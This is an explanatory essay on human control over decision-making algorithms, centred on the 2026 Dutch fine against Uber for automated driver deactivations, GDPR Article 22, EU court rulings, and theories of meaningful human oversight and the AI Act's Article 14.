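# How much control people should keep over algorithms, and how much algorithms should have over people

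## Control over algorithms and control by algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by set steps, whether a programmer wrote the steps or a computer learned them from data. Governments and companies run algorithms as software to make decisions about people, gather information about them, and choose which information they see. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much control people should keep over such software and how far it may direct them. Their disagreement also covers software much simpler than advanced AI, some of which does little more than compare an average with a threshold.

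On 21 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the ride-hailing company Uber for how it cut European drivers off from its app between 2018 and 2022. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that relayed the decision, Uber's software recorded driving behaviour and customer ratings, and deactivated accounts with no human assessment when it flagged suspected fraud or too low a rating. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, and low ratings led to temporary or permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

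Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that the company says its policies include human review and a chance to contest a suspension. Uber also says that it never automated a permanent deactivation, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), appeared on 8 October 2026.

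### Four powers

Control over a driver's account consists of at least four powers: collecting the data, setting the rule, deciding the case, and reversing the decision. Each power can belong to a different person, or to no one.

Uber collected trip data through its app and star ratings from riders. Drivers produced most of this data by working but could see little of it. WIE International, a Dutch foundation that is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, alleges in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (2026), an extract from the writ, that drivers do not know exactly which data the company uses or what it concludes from them. No court has yet tested that allegation.

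Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a set of slides for Minnesota's labour department, describes how the company removes drivers with low ratings in the United States. A driver's rating is the average of the last 500 ratings from riders, and each city has a minimum, which was 4.5 stars in Minneapolis–Saint Paul. Uber warns drivers who come close to the minimum. A driver who falls below it loses access until he or she completes a course, then has several trips in which to raise the average, and loses the account permanently if it stays too low. If a driver's other riders all gave five stars, the sixty-third one-star rating among the 500 would bring the average below 4.5. Nobody needs to exercise judgment at that point, because someone at Uber has already chosen the minimum, the number of ratings to average and which ratings to leave out. In August 2023 the company stopped counting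 one- and two-star ratings from abusive riders, and complaints about matters outside a driver's control, such as traffic. Uber says it values drivers' feedback on its policies, but this does not give them a vote.

The Dutch fine centres on the power to decide the case, which the regulator found that software held. The fine rests mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. PPC Land points out that the law does not forbid scoring drivers or deactivating them. Uber could have kept its data and its minimum rating if an employee had made a real assessment of each file before the decision.

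Uber's staff hold most of the power to reverse a driver's removal. Uber's *Understanding why drivers can lose access to their accounts*, the company's current policy page for Italy, promises a manual human review. Outside the most serious cases, it lets drivers request a review of any removal that lasts more than seven days and that they cannot resolve themselves. It is hard to tell from outside how much these reviews help drivers. By September 2023 a Somali community organisation in Minnesota had submitted 51 cases for review, and Uber had reactivated about 12% of them, or roughly six drivers, but this figure does not show how many of the other 45 had a good case. Uber's slides list the grounds for reversal: new and relevant information, an error in the process, or evidence that a rider was abusing the complaints system. A driver who simply thinks that 4.5 is the wrong minimum rating therefore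 has no ground of appeal. Courts and regulators can also check the company's decisions, but they act slowly. The French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, six years before the fine.

### Automated decisions, decision support and the loop

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes and puts into effect without human judgment of the case. Decision support is software that gives a score or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. An earlier dispute over Uber's drivers shows why the two are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper.

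In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber described a form of decision support, in which software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two members of its risk team took the final step, under instructions to consider other facts as well. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court nevertheless found that three of the four removals were based solely on automated processing. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had given those three drivers a chance to put their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation, and the court accepted that a person had really intervened in that case. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, uses the phrase "only a symbolic act" to summarise the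 court's view of Uber's human reviews.

One reason a human reviewer may have no effect on a decision is that the organisation leaves them no room for judgement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags as an underperformer for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. An assessor who is allowed to take the appointment into account adds something to the decision. If assessors have no room to judge whether such facts are relevant, the decision could still count as solely automated, according to the draft.

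A reviewer may also have room to disagree with a system but not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that a process in which people defer in this way is in effect automated. Its example, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the grade. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of bias, since officers would often agree with a good tool too. The important question is whether an officer would notice a wrong grade and override it, that is, make a decision that departs from the algorithm's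 recommendation.

Engineers and officials describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. A human in the loop approves each decision. In the Australian Government's *Key terms*, this person reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. A human on the loop watches the system run and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results but is not involved in individual cases. *Principles into Practice*, which applies these terms to military AI, adds that a human over the loop may have too little information to know when to intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "human in command" for people who determine a system's high-level functioning, which is nearly the same as a human over the loop.

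At Uber, an employee who reviewed each flagged account before the driver lost it would be in the loop. An employee who monitored deactivations as they happened and could halt them would be on the loop. The managers who chose the minimum rating were over the loop, so it is misleading to say that no human was involved, even though no human reviewed the driver's case.

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person monitors a system, evaluates its outputs and can intervene. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists the interventions as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output.

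### Information about people and information for people

Uber's decisions about drivers depended on what it knew, or believed it knew, about them. Collecting and inferring facts about people is one kind of information gathering that algorithms do. Some of these facts are records, such as a route or a star rating, and others are inferences. Sterling reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers after inferring that they had taken unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, or had accepted trips without intending to complete them. A map can help show whether a detour was necessary, but a claim about what a driver intended is a guess. Inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from recorded data is called profiling, and a wrong inference can harm someone even when every record behind it is accurate.

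Other algorithms find and rank information for people. Search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants reduce a very large amount of material to a short list or a single answer. Software that selects and orders the items a person sees is called a recommender system. It influences people through what it shows, the order it shows it in, and what it leaves out, but it makes no decisions about them, and they can ignore everything on the screen.

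Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, set out how this influence works. The software picks an action, such as which videos to suggest. The user responds by clicking or not clicking, which reveals something about the user and also fixes how well the software has scored. The cycle then repeats, with the software's predictions adjusted. In its idealised form the software chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility, given the present state *s* of its environment, which here includes the user:

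EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

P is the estimated probability that the action will lead to a new state *s′*, for instance one in which the user has clicked. U is the value of that result, and the sum runs over all possible results. This type of software continually learns P from the user's behaviour, while the designer chooses U and keeps it fixed. Users' clicks therefore shape the predictions but not the goal. If the goal is clicks, the software will serve users well to the extent that they click on what is good for them. Burr and colleagues observe that technical writing often treats relevance to the user and click rate as the same quantity, though they may differ.

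Real systems often collect information about people and select information for them at the same time. A feed ranks better when it has profiled its reader. In an example from the same article, ride-hailing apps use the scores of drivers and passengers to match them automatically, so a driver's score is both a record about the driver and a means of finding the passenger a car. People nonetheless want different things from the two. They may want to see or correct the information about themselves, or prevent its collection. They may also want to change the goal used to select information for them, or choose another selector.

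### Autonomy, freedom of choice and agency

Three values recur in arguments about control over and by algorithms, and people often use their names interchangeably. Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. Freedom of choice is having real options and being able to take any of them. Agency is the capacity to act and to affect what happens.

A driver might take up platform work because she can stop at three o'clock to collect her children. If a second platform in her city would accept her tomorrow, she has freedom of choice between platforms but no say in Uber's minimum rating. She can leave Uber to escape that rule, but she cannot change it, and the other company may well have a minimum of its own. If the second platform closes, she loses much of her freedom of choice but keeps much of her agency. She can still keep the car cleaner, turn down trips, ask for a review,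 or complain to a human rights organisation, as 171 French drivers did in a case that eventually led to the fine. A sudden deactivation would remove much of what she can do on the platform but would not change her values. Her autonomy could also wear away while her account stays open. If she drifts, a few trips at a time, into working the evenings that the app rewards, and one day finds that she no longer collects her children though she never decided to stop, she has lost some autonomy without losing an option.

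Whether the driver is autonomous in her ordinary work depends on which account of autonomy is right. On procedural accounts, developed by philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a person is autonomous if she endorses her own motives on reflection. Later versions add that she must be someone who would still endorse them if she knew how she came to have them. A driver who thinks ratings are a fair way to keep bad drivers off the road can therefore live under Uber's rule autonomously. Relational accounts hold that autonomy also depends on a person's standing among others. Marina Oshana, who defends a strong version, argues that someone whose circumstances leave another party in charge of her life lacks autonomy, however content she is. On this view, Uber's power to rewrite the standards when it likes counts against the driver's autonomy, even if Uber never uses that power badly.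 Political philosophers use the term domination for being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not it is used. Defenders of procedural accounts object that the relational view overrides the judgment of people who have thought about a subordinate position and accepted it. The usual reply is that people adapt their wishes to what they can get, so their acceptance proves little. If a procedural account is right, the main danger is hidden influence on beliefs and desires, which is a reason to look closely at feeds and assistants. Relational accounts imply that even an open, accurate and well-meant rule can be a problem if the people who live under it cannot contest it.

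Six views differ on how much control people should keep over algorithms and how much algorithms should have over people. The first is that a person should make every serious decision about another person. The second is that people should supervise systems that otherwise run by themselves. The third is that the decision should go to whichever is more accurate, the person or the algorithm. The fourth is that algorithms may guide people's choices for their own good. The fifth is that each person should control their own data and ranking. The sixth is that workers, users and citizens should control the systems together.

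## The case for a human decision

On the first view, only a person should decide such serious matters as whether to jail, house, dismiss or lend to someone. The argument does not depend on people being more accurate than software. It runs from two premises to a conclusion:

1. Whoever makes a serious decision about a person owes that person a hearing and reasons.
2. Only someone who can answer for the decision, and who knows what it is to be on the receiving end of one, can give a real hearing and real reasons.
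3. A person must therefore make the decision.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows why the first premise matters. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Reasons for the decision would have told Taylor what to correct, and a hearing would have let her correct it. But neither strictly requires a human decider. A system that showed Taylor her file and accepted corrections might have caught the same mistake, so the argument rests mostly on its second premise.

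Part of that premise is that officials are answerable for their decisions. An applicant can ask an official to defend a refusal, and a superior or a court can overrule or discipline the official for it. Software has no job or reputation to lose. A critic will point out that the agency or company behind the software does have a reputation, and that a court can fine it. Defenders of human decisions can accept this and still object that a fine years later gives the applicant nobody to argue with at the time of the refusal.

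The other part is about what the decider has at stake. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call a judgment role-reversible when the people making it could face the same kind of judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict could one day stand trial before other jurors, which gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality. It also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, since the people who apply the criminal law also live under it. Because a machine cannot be put on trial in this sense, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

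Better software does not weaken this argument, because the argument is not about results. A sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that it would hold even if machines became superior in every utilitarian sense. The paper adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten the sentences of everyone who is seriously ill, but it would be applying a more lenient rule. Mercy, as people usually understand it, means sparing someone whom the rule would punish.

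The argument is strongest for juries and weaker elsewhere. A bank employee who refuses a loan to a street trader may never need such a loan, and an employee who reviews flagged drivers may never drive for the platform. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson themselves defend human judgment only in certain spheres, not for every serious decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) goes further in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility matters only because it serves other ends, which a democracy might secure under AI judges by different means. For example, if the end is restraint, the legislators who set an AI judge's rules would still have to live under them. That reply fails for anyone who thinks it matters in itself that our judges are people like us.

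### Huq's objection

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that defenders of a human decision overrate human decision-makers. He writes about government software that makes many similar decisions, such as who gets welfare or bail, and has enough past data to predict well.

Huq argues that other people's minds are black boxes too, in reply to the common complaint that people cannot challenge a machine's decision because nobody can see how the machine reached it. Judges, for example, may be unable or unwilling to give their real reasons. Investigators can at least test a program by changing one fact about a case and checking whether the result changes, and engineers can choose a simpler model that is easier to explain.

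Huq also argues that adding a person to a well-designed system can make its decisions worse. He cites the US federal sentencing guidelines, a very simple algorithm that judges had to follow until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq considers whether judges were responding to real differences between offenders that the guidelines ignored, but he doubts it. The growing racial gap is harder to defend than the wider variation between judges, which does not prove that they made more mistakes, since the guidelines themselves could have been wrong.

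Huq also finds the appeal to dignity unconvincing. A welfare applicant may have to hear an official, a powerful stranger, list her failings in public, and the official may simply dislike her. She might prefer a machine that does not judge her in that way. Huq offers this as a plausible guess about how people feel, and it needs evidence.

He questions the hope for mercy on different grounds. Mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, and he therefore thinks it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. That conclusion seems hasty, because a defendant may have no right to mercy and still have a good claim to be judged by someone capable of it, just as a job applicant can claim fair consideration without having a right to the job.

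Huq's comparison seriously weakens the claim that human decisions are more transparent or more accurate, but it weakens the argument from answerability less. A judge whose written reasons conceal her motives has still signed them, and an appeal court can reverse her if the reasons are bad. The comparison does show that having a human decide is not enough, since an official who ranks each applicant in two minutes without listening has not given any of them a hearing. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that people's flaws do not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations.

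Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. He leaves open what else privacy, equality and due process would require. An applicant could use this right to challenge a bad system, but it would help her little if the system performed well on average but got her case wrong.

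Huq also moves closer to his opponents by accepting that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what courts do. He was judging the predictive software of 2020. Language models can now read an applicant's letter, discuss the ethics of her case and write fluent reasons, so the case for human decisions can no longer rely much on what machines can't do. The arguments from answerability and role reversal still apply, because neither depends on how capable the machine is.

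Some legal scholars who worry about human agency have also lost confidence in the right to a human decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) examines the reasons for this right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on every one. He wants the law to stop relying on humans in the loop alone and to find other ways to foster human agency.

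### A right to contest

A weaker position is that a machine may decide first, as long as the person affected still gets a hearing and reasons. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people in the United States should have a legal right to challenge AI decisions about them. They base this right on due process, the American constitutional tradition that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property, and adapt it to cover private companies as well. US proposals have mostly relied on checks of whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments, and Kaminski and Urban want to add an individual right to these.

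Ways of contesting a decision can be sorted by how precise their rules are and by how much substantive protection they give beyond procedure. US credit card law is precise and gives substantive protection. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can make the card company investigate within a fixed time, and the company may not collect the disputed amount meanwhile. The GDPR's right to contest is much vaguer. It does not specify how a company must hear the challenge or what a person has to show to win.

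A right to contest and a right to a human decision differ mainly in when a person reviews the case. A driver who can only appeal after an automated deactivation has no income from the platform while she waits. Under a right to a human decision, a person would have to review her case before she lost any income. A right to contest is cheaper because staff review only the cases that people challenge, but it helps only those who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it.

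One of Huq's points applies here too. People who are refused a loan will appeal, and people who get one by mistake will not. Appeals therefore correct errors in only one direction, and reviewers may add new ones. That can be acceptable where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval, but it is harder to accept in bail decisions, where a mistaken release can seriously harm a third person.

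### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 combines the two claims. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the decision is serious enough, so that is the first thing to check. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Targeted advertising usually falls below the threshold. The GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations, where the argument from role reversal is strongest. A separate EU directive covers those.

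Taken literally, the word "solely" would leave Article 22 covering almost nothing, because people design every system and choose its data. Huq therefore argues that a right to a human decision only makes sense if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified the person. European regulators read Article 22 in much the same way, and they do not count an employee merely signing off the result as human involvement.

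If the decision is both serious and solely automated, the law prohibits it unless one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, face stricter conditions. In many ordinary cases, then, Article 22 gives people a right to contest a machine's decision but not a right to have a person make it in the first place.

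Scholars long disagreed about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right to object. In 2020, Huq described it as an opt-out. The EU Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023, ruling in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, that the article is a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody has complained.

The same ruling widened the meaning of "decision". A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant nothing because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. Producing a score with software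 that looks like decision support can therefore count in law as making the decision, even if a bank employee takes the final step. The ruling does not forbid credit scoring, which can still fall under one of the exceptions.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court ruled that this means an explanation, in a form the person can understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. Telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result may be enough. Huq mentions this kind of test in his reply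 about opacity. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

This right to an explanation makes the right to contest more useful, since a customer who does not know what counted against her can only guess at what to dispute. But the right to an explanation does not require the company to have good reasons. If the company explains that people with her address often fail to pay, she has an accurate answer but still cannot show that she would have paid.

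American courts have been more cautious. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge may use the score but has to make the decision.

### The dispute over Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would have listed the cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of setting out a right with exceptions. The three cases were the same as before, but the Commission added that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly and have asked whether a less intrusive method would do. Under the proposal a bank could have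 automated every loan decision even if it had staff available to make them.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that the change had been dropped from a first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Summaries by SCL, a British technology law association, and in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) list many changes to the GDPR, including more time to report data breaches and new rules on sensitive data in AI systems, but none to Article 22. This suggests that the member states still want to leave the article unchanged, though the summaries may have left a change out.

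The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that ranks members by their amendments' likely effect on privacy. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, citing the Austrian privacy group noyb, that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members have pushed to keep the law as it is, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the package. The old wording of Article 22 therefore still applies, and the Commission's version could in principle return in the negotiations.

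Britain has already made a larger change with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general ban on serious decisions made solely by software that it inherited from the EU. Organisations may now make most such decisions by software alone, provided they tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and offer human intervention. The older restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision for the first time, as one with no meaningful human involvement.

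A British customer who is refused a loan has nearly the same safeguards as a French one, because the French bank can usually rely on the contract exception. The two laws differ more for someone who has no contract with the organisation and has not consented, such as a person listed as a suspect in a fraud-prevention database. In the EU, a company generally needs a specific law authorising it to make a serious automated decision about that person. In Britain, it needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data and must provide the safeguards. British law has in effect moved from requiring a human decision towards giving people the right to contest an automated one.

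### Two laws for the workplace

California and Italy passed rules in 2026 on the use of software to dismiss workers. From July 2027, California's SB 947 will require a human to corroborate decisions to discipline or fire someone. Italy's Decree 179 makes a dismissal void if no human decided it, but it exempts the selection of job candidates.

SB 947 covers discipline as well as firing, so it can help a worker before she loses her job, while the Italian rule on void dismissals applies only once she has been fired. The Italian rule also exempts candidate selection, so it doesn't protect people whom software rejects before a manager has read their applications. They can still rely on Article 22, because the GDPR applies in Italy and its examples include automated recruitment.

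The duties also differ. Corroborating a claim, in the ordinary sense of the word, means finding other evidence for it. A manager who receives a report that a warehouse worker is too slow would have to check whether anything else supports it. The Italian rule is about who makes the decision. It is closer to the first view's conclusion, but unless the courts insist on more, a manager could comply in form by adopting the software's verdict. A duty to corroborate is harder to meet by just signing off on that verdict, but it concerns evidence and does not by itself require the manager to hear the worker's side.

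Italy's remedy is unusually strong. A void dismissal has no legal effect, and under Italian employment law the worker can generally return to the job and claim lost pay, so an employer gains nothing by skipping the human decision and paying a modest fine. A duty to corroborate does not in itself determine whether a worker fired in breach of it gets the job back. It may still change more in California, where employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, than in Italy, where they already need one.

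### Whether people use these rights

In a Dutch survey, nearly two in five people did not know about their right to a human decision. To use it, a person must also realise that software made the decision, find out who ran the software, and think a challenge is worth the effort. In the SCHUFA case, the lender and the maker of the score were different companies, and many applicants would not have known which one to ask.

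Pursuing the right can take persistence. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which concerned a phone contract for €10 a month, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain itself. The company challenged the order in court and lost. The customer then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the result. The city refused, so the customer went to another court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. Few people would go so far. Uber's French drivers complained as a group.

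Huq thinks individuals are too erratic to rely on as a safeguard, and that scattered people with little power will rarely correct a powerful institution by using their rights one at a time. He suggests frequent audits instead. Kaminski and Urban can answer that audits and individual challenges find different mistakes. An audit might show that a background check is right 98% of the time, but Catherine Taylor would probably not have learned from it that she was among the other 2%.

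A low number of challenges to automated decisions is hard to interpret, because people may stay silent when they are satisfied, when they do not know their rights, or when they expect to lose. To distinguish these reasons, organisations would have to publish how many serious automated decisions they make, how many people ask for a human to intervene, and how often the intervention changes the result. Researchers could also tell a random group of refused applicants about this right and compare how often they use it and win with how often other refused applicants do.

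A prohibition depends less on public awareness than a right to contest does. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a regulator can act against an unlawful automated decision even if the person affected has never heard of Article 22. Safeguards such as human intervention help only those who ask for them. Britain's reform relies more on these safeguards, so public ignorance of them does more harm there.

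## The case for human supervision

On the second view, software may decide serious matters as long as a person can understand what it does, correct its mistakes and stop it. The supervisor need not judge every case, so this approach suits work with too many cases for staff to review individually, such as checking millions of trips for fraud. The supervisor mainly deals with what software handles badly, such as an unusual case or a rule that no longer fits the circumstances.

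Supporters can also argue that good supervision protects people better than a token human decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that an employee who rubber-stamps outputs is in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight. An attentive supervisor on the loop may prevent more harm without deciding any case herself. Defenders of a human decision would not accept this arrangement, because a driver whose file the supervisor never opens gets no hearing from her.

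### Meaningful human control

The control this view requires is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Article 36, a British campaign group, made the term prominent from 2013 in papers arguing that international law should require such control over each attack. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes two premises behind it. One is that it is wrong to let machines use force without any human control. The other is that some human control is too limited to count. For example, a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

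Many states preferred the idea of meaningful human control to a ban on autonomous weapons. It allowed some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and nobody had to define autonomy first. But it left open what makes control meaningful.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will to propose conditions for human control over technology. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued, roughly, that a person controls an action if it comes from her own capacity to respond to reasons. The paper adapts this idea into two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, tracing, is that someone who designs or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does.

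*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on whether a system's behaviour changes when the relevant reasons change. This is more abstract than the causal link engineers usually think of as control, such as the one between a steering wheel and the wheels of a car.

Suppose Nadia reviews fraud flags at a ride-hailing company. The software has flagged a driver for a six-kilometre detour, which he took because the police had closed a bridge. The closure is a good reason to leave his account alone. The system, which includes the software, Nadia and her instructions, tracks that reason if it leaves his account alone because of the closure. Nadia could check a map and lift the flag, or the software could use data on road closures and never raise it. If her instructions are to confirm every flag for a detour over five kilometres, the system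 fails to track the reason, even though a person gives the final approval.

Someone also has to decide whose reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, makes this point when applying the theory to medicine. In the drivers' case, the company wants to stop fraud cheaply, while the drivers want to keep earning until someone has checked the facts. A system could respond well to the company's reasons and badly to the drivers'.

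Tracing requires that at least one person who helps design or run the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nadia could be that person if she knows how the detour rule works and when it fails, and so could an engineer or a manager. But if the engineer who wrote the rule has left, the manager sees only weekly totals, and Nadia sees only a red label, nobody can explain why the system works or notice when it stops working. The system is then not under meaningful human control, even if it still clears every honest driver.

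### Four conditions for a good supervisor

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and say little about how a company should organise Nadia's job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

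- causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it
- self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it through
- fitting intentions: she wants to do what her role is for

The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the system.

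Nadia's review could fail on any one of them. She would lack causal power if she clicked "override" and the suspension went ahead anyway because another program had already locked the account. The EDPS report on human oversight describes a real case from 2020, when a UK algorithm gave about 40% of students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

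Nadia would lack epistemic access if her screen showed a fraud score of 0.87 but neither the route nor an explanation of the score. According to the same report, judges and police officers in the Basque Country often had too little training to interpret the results of a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner.

A supervisor who has the power to intervene and all the information she needs can still lose concentration in the seventh hour of a dull shift. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep the driver attentive. Sterz and colleagues would count such a lapse as a failure of self-control, even in a conscientious employee, if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

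Finally, Nadia would lack fitting intentions if the company paid her a bonus for each fraud she confirmed. Something similar happened in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated income matching to reclaim welfare payments from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many processed notices without a proper review.

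The report lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight: two about the technology, seven about how people and technology interact, and three about how people behave. One of these, that a system will hand control to a person in unusual cases, is especially dangerous for the second view. The system may not recognize that a case is unusual, or may have no way to hand it over. If the company's software suspends the drivers it scores as certain frauds and sends Nadia only the doubtful cases, she will never see its most confident mistakes.

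### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns this view into law for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that companies use to monitor workers or to decide whether to end their contracts. Article 14 requires designers to make such systems open to effective human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, the provider of a system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

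- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for example with a stop button

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

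Most of the list concerns causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues point out that it covers the system's output but not its input, so Nadia could have a clear explanation of a score and no way to see that the score rests on a faulty GPS signal. The article has no direct equivalent for fitting intentions. It is also unclear how an inspector would test for any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system well enough.

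A stop button helps less when software acts faster than anyone can follow. This applies most clearly to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that intervening after an agent has started may not be effective enough, and that people should also plan their oversight in advance. It is less clear whether the company that builds the agent or the one that uses it should do this planning.

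None of these duties applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the member states gave final approval to amendments that postpone them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that scores workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement.

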